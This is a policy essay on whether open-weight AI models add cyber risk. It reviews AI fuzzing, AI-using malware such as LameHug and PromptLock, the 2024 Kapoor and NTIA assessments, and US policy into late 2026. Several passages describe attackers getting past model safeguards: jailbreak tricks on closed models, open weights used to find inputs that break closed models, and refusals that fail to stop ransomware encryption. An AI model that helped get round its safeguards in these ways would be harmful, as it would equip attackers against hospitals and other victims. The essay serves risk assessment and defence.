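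The following year, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities found with AI-written or AI-improved targets, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. By then the model could also correct a target that misbehaved when it ran and examine the resulting crashes, but it could not yet fix the flaws. In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a crash and writes a patch. The service offers these patches for memory flaws in C and C++ programs, and Google engineers review each one during the trial (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026).

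Other systems now look for flaws by reading the code. In early 2026 the Chrome security team built one around Google's Gemini model and later added open-weight models. One flaw it found had been in the browser for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), two successive Chrome versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

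Google had fuzzed parts of Chrome for years, so fuzzers had presumably missed many of these bugs. The total also includes bugs found by other means, such as reports from outside researchers. The Chrome figures make it look doubtful that fuzzing will remain at least as effective as analysis with language models, which Google researchers still expected in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

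A fuzzer is no longer an adequate substitute for everything a model might find, but fuzzing still has advantages. It produces almost no false alarms, because every report comes with an input that triggers the fault. Kilian and Ingram also note that most projects can't afford to scan continuously with the strongest models. The Chrome team finds fuzzing especially good at exposing faults caused by interactions between distant parts of the code.

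### Where the comparison breaks down

Fuzzers are free to download but take skill to use. The user has to build the program, write fuzz targets, find the code that remains untested and work out what each crash means. Even maintainers struggle with this. GitHub found that several projects in OSS-Fuzz were failing to build, so OSS-Fuzz was not testing them. The same difficulty must have put off many would-be attackers. A model that sets up the tools in response to a plain request removes part of this barrier for both attackers and defenders.

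A list of crashes does not help an unskilled attacker much. Pesoli and colleagues stress how much work it takes to turn a crash into an attack. The attacker has to find out whether the fault gives any useful control over the program, make the exploit reliable, and then get it past the defences of a real target. A fuzzer does none of this. Metasploit can supply the later steps for a known flaw, but it has no module for a newly discovered one.

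Many attacks also require combining several flaws. The 13-year-old Chrome flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines code from web pages, but only after using another flaw to take over the process that displays the page. A fuzzer reports the two flaws separately, if it finds them at all, and a person has to see that they can be combined.

For a model that can only assist, the older tools are a fair comparison and support a low estimate of marginal risk. Suppose an expert needs two weeks to find a usable flaw and eight weeks to turn it into a reliable attack (both figures are invented). A model that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten weeks to eight, but someone who could not do the remaining work would still have no attack. A good fuzzer may already have saved some of those two weeks.

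The comparison fails for a model that can do all ten weeks of work by itself, because fuzzers and Metasploit together cannot replace the expert, and the shortage of experts is one limit on attacks. Anthropic has already demonstrated autonomous exploit development with Mythos Preview, a closed model. If an open model can do the same, a low estimate of its marginal risk has to be based on what attackers can already do with other AI models, or on how quickly defenders can use the open model to find and fix their own flaws.

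## Malware and the evidence the assessments asked for

Many attackers can get in through an old flaw or a careless employee, so they don't need a new exploit. They still need malware that works on the victim's machines and gets past the security software there. For a language model, producing that malware means writing and adapting fairly ordinary code, which is a different task from finding an unknown flaw.

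The defences differ too. No patch helps when an employee willingly runs a malicious attachment. Defenders rely instead on mail filters, on software that recognises known malware or suspicious behaviour, on isolating infected machines, and on backups. AI affects these unequally. A model that rewrites a program for every victim could defeat software that looks for known code, but a hospital can restore its files from a good backup whoever or whatever wrote the ransomware. (Backups are less help when the attacker also threatens to publish stolen patient records, which ransomware gangs now often do.)

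### The case against open release in 2023

The cyber study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed in 2024 was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They thought that some models in the near future would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. The paper lists possible misuses from propaganda to biological weapons, and has one paragraph on cyberattacks.

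They write that language models could already help write malware. As models improved, attackers might produce customised malware faster and vary it more, which would make defences harder to build. They cite some evidence that AI-generated malware could evade detection systems designed for less varied, human-written programs.

Nearly all of this applies to closed models as well. The paper argues against open weights in particular elsewhere, mostly on the grounds that the developer loses control after release. Seger and colleagues concede in a footnote that open release is not to blame for misuse as such, since people can also misuse closed models with weak restrictions. They also describe how researchers used the weights of open models to find inputs that made closed models, including GPT-4, obey harmful requests. An open model can therefore add risk even if the attacker uses a closed one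 to carry out the attack.

Their discussion of the offence-defence balance is less relevant to malware than it looks. They argue that publishing ordinary software tends to favour defenders because its flaws are easy to fix, whereas flaws in AI models are hard to diagnose and the fixes are imperfect. They tentatively conclude that open release of capable models tends to favour attackers. But this argument is mostly about flaws in the AI models themselves, so it does little to show whether a malware author gains more from a model than a hospital's security team does. They also take a more relevant factor from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, which is how likely an attacker was to get the same capability without the publication. This is close to the marginal-risk question, but they did not apply it to malware.

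### How the 2024 review marked it

Kapoor and colleagues assessed Seger and colleagues' argument against their six steps and found three missing and three incomplete. Seger and colleagues described the threat of malware creation "in very broad terms", with no clear attackers. On existing risk, they didn't discuss how common malware attacks already were or how much harm they did. Kapoor and colleagues gave them some credit on existing defences for mentioning bug bounties, but found no analysis of how well these work.

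On marginal risk, the review found no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident by helping someone create malware, and no comparison with what an attacker could learn from the internet or get from a closed model. It again gave partial credit on ease of defence for the bounties, but noted that Seger and colleagues had not considered language models as tools for defenders. On uncertainty, they had called the offence-defence balance tentative but had not examined it for cybersecurity or specified the attackers' resources.

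These marks seem mostly fair. The credit for bounties may be generous, since Seger and colleagues recommend them for reports of unsafe behaviour in AI models, which would do little against ransomware. The demand for incidents is harder to meet, because Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about the next generation of models, which nobody could yet have used in an attack. They thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme risks. They could still have compared open models with the internet and closed models.

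The review cautions that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. The gaps mean only that the study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk.

### Who should have to prove what

That standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that open release adds risk. Seger and colleagues put more of it on the developer. They consider it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, and they want developers to assess the risks rigorously before release, including what fine-tuning might add.

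Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. If developers had to prove this before release, they could not release any model, and the same rule would have kept Metasploit off the internet. But nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release, so releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one by a few months. Outsiders also cannot test a model they do not have, so before release the developer is often the only one who can produce the evidence.

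It seems reasonable to split the burden of proof between developers and governments. Developers should have to test how much a model helps with malware compared with existing tools and closed models, and publish the results, since testing costs little compared with training. A government that wants to forbid a release should have to show that the extra help is substantial. This split made little difference for the open models of 2023, but it matters a lot for a model that can run most of an attack.

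### Threat, existing risk and existing defences

Kapoor and colleagues did not apply their own steps to malware. Separating two uses of a model makes this easier. An attacker can use a model to write malware before an attack, or the malware can send requests to a model while it runs on the victim's computer. The possible attackers include novices who cannot program, professional criminals and state agencies.

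The existing risk is high. Ransomware dates back to at least 1989, and gangs have long rented theirs out to other criminals. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such gang, LockBit, accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. Because a novice could rent professional ransomware without writing any code, a model that writes it adds less risk than it otherwise would. Existing defences are the filters, detection software, isolation and backups described above, but small organisations often lack some of them.

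Evidence of marginal risk was the emptiest step in early 2024. Since 2025, security companies and government agencies have documented several cases.

### LameHug

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails sent to government bodies by someone posing as a ministry official. The attachment looked like a PDF but contained a program that collects information about the computer, copies documents and sends everything to the attackers. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (CERT-UA, 2025) links the emails, with moderate confidence, to the hacking group APT28. Russian special services control the group, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP.

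LameHug contained fixed descriptions of what to collect. It sent them to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. According to *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), it was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation.

The openness of Qwen made little difference here. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access tokens, rather than running it themselves. Hugging Face could therefore cancel the tokens, much as the provider of a closed model can block an account. A closed model would probably have worked just as well, because listing a computer's hardware and copying documents are routine jobs for a system administrator. The attackers could also have done without a model by writing the commands into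 the program, as earlier malware writers did.

IBM analysts suggested that using a model to generate commands during an attack lets attackers change tactics without sending new malware, which might make detection harder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. But the request to the model can also reveal the malware. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide for security teams, points out that such traffic to Hugging Face is abnormal in most company networks.

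### PromptLock

PromptLock, the best-known ransomware built on an open model, has no known victims. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* that PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. ESET added on 3 September that academic researchers had contacted the company about a prototype that closely resembled PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirmed that the program came from Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues.

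The paper by Raz and colleagues is more useful as an experiment. They set up a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and filled them with 200 to 500 files at a time, ten of them sensitive. Their program prompted one of two open OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, to write code for each stage of the attack. The model had to list the files, pick out the valuable ones, decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note.

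On average, the smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. Encryption on the company server worked in 80% of the smaller model's runs and 90% of the larger one's. However, the smaller model wrote the cipher correctly in only one of its eight successful runs. Raz and colleagues say an attacker could usually correct for the mistakes when decrypting, but that some mistakes could make the files unrecoverable. That would reduce the attacker's income, since victims pay to get their files back.

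The models' built-in safeguards had some effect. The larger model often refused to write code that read out private files, and it completed that step in only 10–40% of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90–100% for the smaller model. But a refusal did not end the attack. In one run the researchers examined closely, the larger model refused to read the files, but the program still encrypted them, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

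Raz and colleagues tested only open models, so it is unclear whether openness mattered. They expected cloud providers to block the requests and suspend the accounts, and they wanted to show what anyone with ordinary hardware could do. The expectation is plausible, but a closed model might also have complied with many of the requests, since each looked legitimate on its own and the researchers used no special techniques to get around the safeguards. The 2024 review had found that Seger and colleagues' paper also lacked a comparison with closed models.

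The price of using a closed model would not have led an attacker to choose open weights. Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's rates for GPT-5, a closed model, and they cite average ransom payments of over $2 million.

They also argue that automation could make small victims worth attacking. This is possible, but the prototype starts on a machine the attacker has already broken into. It does not spread through a network, hide from security software or negotiate a payment. If a gang still needs people for those jobs, cheaper code for the middle of the attack does not make attacking a small clinic much more profitable.

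### Malware that relied on commercial AI

Other malware authors have used commercial AI for similar work, and these cases are better evidence about substitutes than LameHug or PromptLock. The 2025 and February 2026 editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describe several programs that call Google's closed model Gemini, and the May 2026 edition describes another. The most impressive example of AI-written malware appears in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026).

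| Program | AI involved | What the AI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Rewrote the malware's own code to avoid antivirus software (experimental) | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already installed on the victim's computer | Searched for passwords and other secrets | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Wrote code that downloads and starts further malware (probably a proof of concept) | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
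| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Operated the screen of an infected Android phone | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| VoidLink | TRAE, a commercial coding tool from ByteDance | Wrote a Linux malware framework of over 88,000 lines | Check Point Research |

A single developer used AI to build the VoidLink malware in under a week, following a plan that allowed 30 weeks for three teams. Check Point first thought a coordinated group had built it. The developer was already an expert, so this is an example of AI making a skilled attacker much faster rather than turning a novice into one.

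Google cut off some attackers by disabling the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. This may only have slowed them down, since PROMPTSPY's operators could send it new access keys remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found attackers registering accounts automatically and abusing free trials to keep their access to premium models. Someone who runs an open model on a private server doesn't need a provider's accounts or keys, and that is probably the main advantage open weights gave malware authors in this period.

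Open models do not seem to have been worth much to criminals in early 2026. Check Point Research found criminals of all skill levels trying them to escape bans and keep their activities private, but commercial models remained the productive choice. On one forum, people put the cost of a good private set-up at $5,000 to $50,000. A seller of attack tools called running models locally "more of a burden than something productive". Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that even Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, ran on commercial ones.

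This evidence may not hold for long. An article in Lawfare discusses an attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them do most of the technical work. It argues that the same person could now get by with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. The article doesn't test this claim, but open models don't have to match the best closed ones to be good enough for routine crime.

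The known cases are also a skewed sample, since Google can see misuse of Gemini but not of models on private servers. Malware that queries a model while running contains evidence of which model it uses, but malware written with a model's help usually doesn't. Google attributes parts of CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, to a language model because the programs are full of filler code. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. But filler does not reveal whether the model was open or closed. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer was careless. Check Point adds that more capable attackers leave few traces on forums, so its account of criminals struggling with local models may mostly describe the less capable ones.

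There is good evidence that open models can perform some of the functions of malware, and that attackers have used one against a government. But there is no documented case of an open release enabling an attack that would not otherwise have happened. LameHug could have used a closed model or a few lines of ordinary code instead. A fair estimate is that the marginal risk for malware was low up to early 2026, though it has been poorly measured.

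### Ease of defence and what the estimate assumes

Raz and colleagues suggest that defenders monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files that raise an alarm, and restrict which language models a company's computers can contact. The restriction works well against malware like LameHug, which uses a well-known service. It is harder to apply when the attacker hosts an open model at an unfamiliar address, although security teams already watch for connections to unfamiliar servers. The size of current models also helps defenders a little. The smaller model in the experiment takes up about 14 GB, so malware cannot easily carry it and has to contact a server.

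Detection could still become harder. In the experiment, no two runs produced identical code, and the program showed few of the usual signs of ransomware, such as reading and overwriting large amounts of data. It showed few of these signs partly because it attacked only a handful of files, and a human programmer could also have limited an attack in this way.

The low estimate also assumes that attackers can keep getting what they want from closed models. Check Point found that this was becoming harder, because simple tricks for getting around the safeguards were failing more often and providers were closing the accounts of people who developed new tricks. If attackers can no longer use closed models instead, the marginal risk of an open model with the same abilities goes up, even though the open model has not changed.

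## The 2024 NTIA report and later official guidance

Kapoor and colleagues chose their own example, so they could leave malware out of their analysis. The NTIA had to cover more, because President Biden's order asked for advice on open models in general. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), also covers weapons, disinformation, competition and research, and deals with every kind of cyberattack in little more than a page. The agency asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It based its findings largely on this input and reported no experiments of its own.

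### Three conditions for a marginal risk

The NTIA defined marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed foundation models or with other technologies. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not. If a closed model would write the same phishing email just as readily, the email does not count.
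2. It is greater for a dual-use foundation model than for other technology. The comparison covers search engines, and also AI models too small to fit the official definition.
3. It comes from future models, over and above what already published weights allow. The agency considered this most relevant to policies that restrict weights, because it is so difficult to "un-release" a model.

The second condition places every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in the baseline, even one that is newer and better than the models under assessment. The agency itself pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. If an 8-billion-parameter model could write working exploits, that risk would fall outside the definition, and a larger model with the same skill would look harmless by comparison. This omission matters for cyberattacks because small models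 are the hardest to monitor. The agency acknowledged the limitation and gave it as one reason to recommend monitoring.

It also admitted that risks meeting all three conditions are hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models already released, so their results provide a baseline for the next model but reveal little about the risk it will add.

### Four kinds of attack

In its discussion of cyberattacks, the NTIA thought that fine-tuning or otherwise changing a published model might be more practical than getting around a closed model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on cyber tasks would be most useful to groups that attack often enough to have their own training data and practice environments. These groups seem more likely to be state agencies or established gangs than beginners.

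The passage goes on to list four ways in which attackers might use open models.

| Kind of attack | What open models might do | Evidence the NTIA cited |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving people) | Clone voices and write phishing emails automatically | An online book about open-source AI |
| Automated discovery and exploitation | Find software flaws and make use of them | An experiment with closed models and a judgement by the NCSC |
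| Malware | Write viruses, ransomware and Trojans | A news report about Llama 2 |
| Attacks on other AI models | Poison their training data, feed them malicious instructions or extract private data | A paper on extracting training data from language models |

Llama 2 is the only open model that the passage connects with real attackers, and the agency described its role inconsistently. The agency wrote in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download other people's login details, but wrote in an endnote that the model "has already helped" them design tools for this. Both statements rely on the same ZDNET article about a finding by the security company CrowdStrike. Neither statement establishes a marginal risk, because the agency did not compare Llama 2 with a closed model or with a script from a hacking forum. The LameHug case has the same weakness, since LameHug could have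 used either.

The experimental evidence on automated discovery and exploitation came from closed models. The NTIA quoted a February 2024 paper by Fang and others, who found that some closed models could "autonomously hack websites". It also cited their later test on 15 known flaws to support its point about fine-tuning. But every open model in that test failed, so the test is poor evidence for what a fine-tuned open model could do.

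Openness probably matters most for attacks on other AI models. The agency repeated the point from Seger and colleagues that attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones. Closed models are much less suitable for developing these attacks, because the provider can watch the attempts. The third condition limits this risk, though, because once a suitable open model is public, releasing a similar one gives attackers little that is new.

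### Why the agency had doubts

The NTIA observed that tools and exploits had for years been reaching attackers with fewer resources, and it thought foundation models might continue that trend without drastically changing cybersecurity. It cited no source for this, but it is probably right about the trend, given how many exploits are public and how long gangs have rented out ransomware. A continuing trend can still do a lot of damage, however. The marginal risk depends on how much faster attacks would spread with an open release than without one, which the agency did not estimate.

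It also pointed to free alternatives online, including closed models, other machine-learning models that detect flaws, and conventional attack tools such as Metasploit. Metasploit mainly covers known flaws, so closed models are the better comparison, at least for attackers who can use them without losing their accounts.

The agency also suggested that hackers might not want to invest time, energy and resources in using open models to update their existing techniques. Check Point Research found similar reluctance among criminals in early 2026. But this reluctance comes from the effort involved, so it should fade if open models become easier to run or good enough to replace more of an attacker's work.

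The agency thought attackers might gain most in the near term from phishing and other social engineering. This moves attention away from vulnerability discovery, the example in both the executive order and the academic assessment, but doesn't show that the risk is small. The agency was also writing about what open weights add, while relying on an NCSC assessment of AI in general. A closed model can write a convincing email too, and its provider can't easily tell a fraudulent invoice reminder from a real one. Open weights would mainly help someone who sends so many messages that a provider would notice, or who wants to clone a voice that a closed service would refuse to copy.

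### An unclear risk and a low one

The NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Kapoor and colleagues had called the marginal risk low, but only for vulnerability discovery, so their finding is compatible with the NTIA's conclusion about cyberattacks as a whole. However, people who cite both as evidence that the risk was small are misreading the NTIA, which did not conclude that the risk was low.

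In the earlier example of an invented country with 100 serious incidents a year, suppose one adviser estimates that a release will add about 4. Another thinks it could add anything from 0 to 40 and cannot narrow the range. Both might advise against a ban today, but the second has a much stronger reason to gather better information and should change the advice sooner if evidence of harm emerges. The NTIA was in the second adviser's position, which is why most of its recommendations are about gathering evidence.

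### How independent the two assessments are

The NTIA's report overlaps a good deal with the academic assessment, starting with the method, so it is less of a second opinion than it appears. Bommasani and others sent the NTIA a comment that defined marginal risk as the increase in risk "relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". The agency's definition uses the same two comparisons and also gives search engines as an example. The agency may not have taken the approach from that comment, since many other commenters asked for it too, but some of them had got it from the same researchers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, for instance, cited Kapoor and colleagues.

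Some of the evidence also overlaps. The agency cited Kapoor and colleagues and a MITRE catalogue of attack techniques for its point about free tools, but it cited only Kapoor and colleagues for its point about reluctant attackers. If they were wrong about attackers' reluctance, both assessments are wrong for the same reason. The agency's agreement on these points therefore gives a reader who already knows the 2024 paper little reason to become more confident in them.

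The main outside source is the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. In the passage the NTIA quotes, the NCSC expected the discovery and exploitation of flaws to "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term. It judged it "highly likely" that any limited gain would go to attackers who were already capable. But it also saw a "realistic possibility" that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread.

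UK government analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80–90%, and "realistic possibility" to mean about 40–50%. So the NCSC was fairly confident that beginners would gain little at first, but saw a nearly even chance that this protection would weaken later. The NTIA included both judgements only in an endnote, although the second is one of the best arguments for the monitoring it proposed.

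### The evidence for defence

The NTIA expected the privacy, adaptability and lower running costs of open models to help defenders too. These are real advantages over closed models, but the agency's example, a threat-detection model called Security-BERT, is less convincing. The NTIA acknowledges in an endnote that the model is too small to be a dual-use foundation model, so under the agency's second condition, a benefit that Security-BERT already provides would not be marginal.

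The larger claim is that open models could strengthen defence "at scale" by finding flaws that would otherwise go undetected. On NTIA's *Public Safety* web page, the endnote for this claim cites papers on fake news, watermarks and the training of language models, which have nothing to do with finding software flaws. The page mistakenly repeats the following endnote in place of the correct one, which appears in the PDF and cites the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy and the scanning services of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

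Those sources concern defensive vulnerability scanning and discovery, but the agency cited them only to show that such work is important. They are not evidence that open models do it well. The closest the agency came to such evidence was a 2022 paper, listed in another endnote, on using language models to fuzz deep-learning software. The agency's case that open models help defenders was therefore about as weak as its case that they help attackers. It also cautioned that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

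### No restriction "at this time"

The NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". It wrote that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they would never be appropriate.

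Restrictions could have meant a ban on publication, export controls, licences for the people who receive weights, or a staged release in which a developer gradually widens access. The agency accepted that such measures might make it harder for criminals and hostile states to build on advanced models. But it thought they could also slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights as speech.

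The NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified. This argument has some merit, but it is an uncomfortable one to make about open models, which nobody can recall after release. The agency itself warned that the evidence for a restriction might arise only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

The NTIA proposed a repeating cycle in which the government would first collect evidence through research, audits and testing, and keep a portfolio of specific risks, each with indicators and thresholds. The government would then compare the indicators with the thresholds, and consider acting if a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could restrict access to models or take other measures, such as improving phishing email filters. The agency admitted that the government did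 not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

The only worked example is about weapons and combines two indicators: the education someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and the difficulty of buying the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the task still required a doctorate and the supplier was heavily regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing.

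The NTIA offered no such grid for cyberattacks and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. Such a grid could compare the skill an attacker needs with the time victims take to install a fix. Without something like it, officials had no agreed point at which an "unclear" cyber risk would become high enough to act on.

### Closed models as an early warning

The most useful part of the plan is probably its leading indicators, which are early signs of what open models will be able to do. One was the abilities of the best closed models, because the NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years. The NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. It also wanted officials to track how quickly open models were catching up.

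The agency called the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones the "policymaking runway". Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated it at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. The executive order had allowed about nine months for this report. At the low end of these estimates, open models could have caught up before a second, similar report was finished, and before any rule was passed.

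A closed model's abilities also provide only a basis for forecasting what open models could do, and they do not show whether attackers would use those models. Still, such forecasts are the only way to get evidence about a future open model before someone publishes it.

The early warning does not fit easily with the NTIA's first condition. If a closed model can write exploits and anyone can subscribe to it, officials have their warning, but attackers can already use the model, so the marginal risk of an equally capable open model looks small. If the developer gives the closed model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, most attackers can't use it, and the marginal risk of an open equivalent is much larger. Officials therefore need to know who can use the closed model as well as what it can do. The NTIA's indicators are mostly about capability, and its report has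 little on access.

### Marginal risk in later guidance

Later official guidance kept the concept of marginal risk. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged against those of closed models and existing technology, the NTIA's two main comparisons. The 2026 edition's warning about incident counts implies that counting attacks will not settle what the NTIA left unclear.

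The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, wrote guidance for developers instead of policymakers. It issued a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024, the same month as the NTIA's report, and a second in January 2025. The second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk and adds material on cyber misuse. The concept is arguably more useful here than in the NTIA's report, because a developer can test a model against existing tools before deciding whether to release the weights, which the NTIA could not do. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a baseline that makes the added risk look small.

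### The monitoring plan after 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA's report. The report was advice and did not legally lapse, but the policy behind it was no longer in force. There is no public sign that any agency later built the portfolio of risks, indicators and thresholds for open models.

Some of the testing that began under President Biden has continued. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, including cyber risks. This resembles the NTIA's proposal to test leading closed models, although developers take part voluntarily.

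The government also evaluates some open models after their release. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that NIST had identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This is useful evidence of the kind the NTIA wanted, but there seems to be no agreed threshold or planned response for when a model crosses it.

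### Whether any US measure restricts open weights

By early December 2026, no US measure in force appeared to restrict the publication of open weights on cyber grounds. The closest early attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, did not cover any model whose weights the developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

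Cyber risk was more prominent in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and tells agencies to protect federal systems against such attacks. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for developing or distributing models.

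Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless restricted two closed models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare reported that the department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

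The episode shows how much easier it is to restrict a closed model than an open one. One company withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide after receiving a single letter, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be withdrawn this way. The episode also made open weights more attractive to legitimate users. Lawfare described how the US defence contractor Palantir urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

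The executive order also led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Under the version that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in August, the government gets 30 days to review a covered model. That version covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it states that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after their release. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that officials might add open models later. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

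This exclusion is strange if the concern is marginal risk. An open model has to be reviewed before release because its developer can't recall the weights afterward, while a review of a closed model is still of some use after release because the developer can change or withdraw the model. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, or as a concession that foreign developers would not take part anyway.

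The US government has done more about the use of Chinese models than about their publication. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found no blanket ban as of October 2026, but described procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American firms may export to it but does not stop anyone from downloading its models.

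Pressure for more was growing in Congress. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee recommends building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, and sharing information about threats. The report has no legal force, and its proposals would mostly help the country adapt to open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It had told the NTIA in 2024 that policy on open models should wait for a better understanding of marginal risk.

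A ban on publication would now achieve less than it might have in 2024. The NTIA warned then that American restrictions would not remove the risk if other countries kept publishing capable models. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee believed that the United States had no open-weight models that could compete with China's at the price and performance customers wanted. A rule for American developers would not apply to the Chinese models that worry Congress most. A ban on using Chinese models would cover American companies, including some that use them for defence, but a criminal abroad could ignore it.

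## A formal model of when release helps attackers more than defenders

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of who gains and loses when a laboratory withholds an AI model. Withholding delays only people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere, so it can delay defenders more than the attackers it targets.

The results are useful mainly as a check on the 2024 assessments, which stated their assumptions in words. Writing those assumptions in symbols makes it clearer what someone would have to measure to test them. Because the mathematics is simple and the numbers are illustrative, the results can't show whether any particular release is wise.

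### What release adds to each group

Kapoor and colleagues reached a single verdict for all attackers, whereas Commey divides the people who might use a model into three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get the model itself. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a closed model's answers, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign model.
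- Opportunistic attackers have few resources and use whatever is cheap and easy to get. More of them appear as access gets easier.
- Distributed defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect software, from the volunteers behind a small library to the IT staff of a hospital.

Suppose a laboratory has a new model for finding software flaws and keeps it closed. Each group may eventually get a substitute, and Commey uses a rate, λ, to describe how quickly. A group with a λ of 0.70 a year waits 1/0.70 years on average, or about 1.4 years. The wait is random, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If a group has several routes to a substitute, such as theft and foreign releases, their rates add up.

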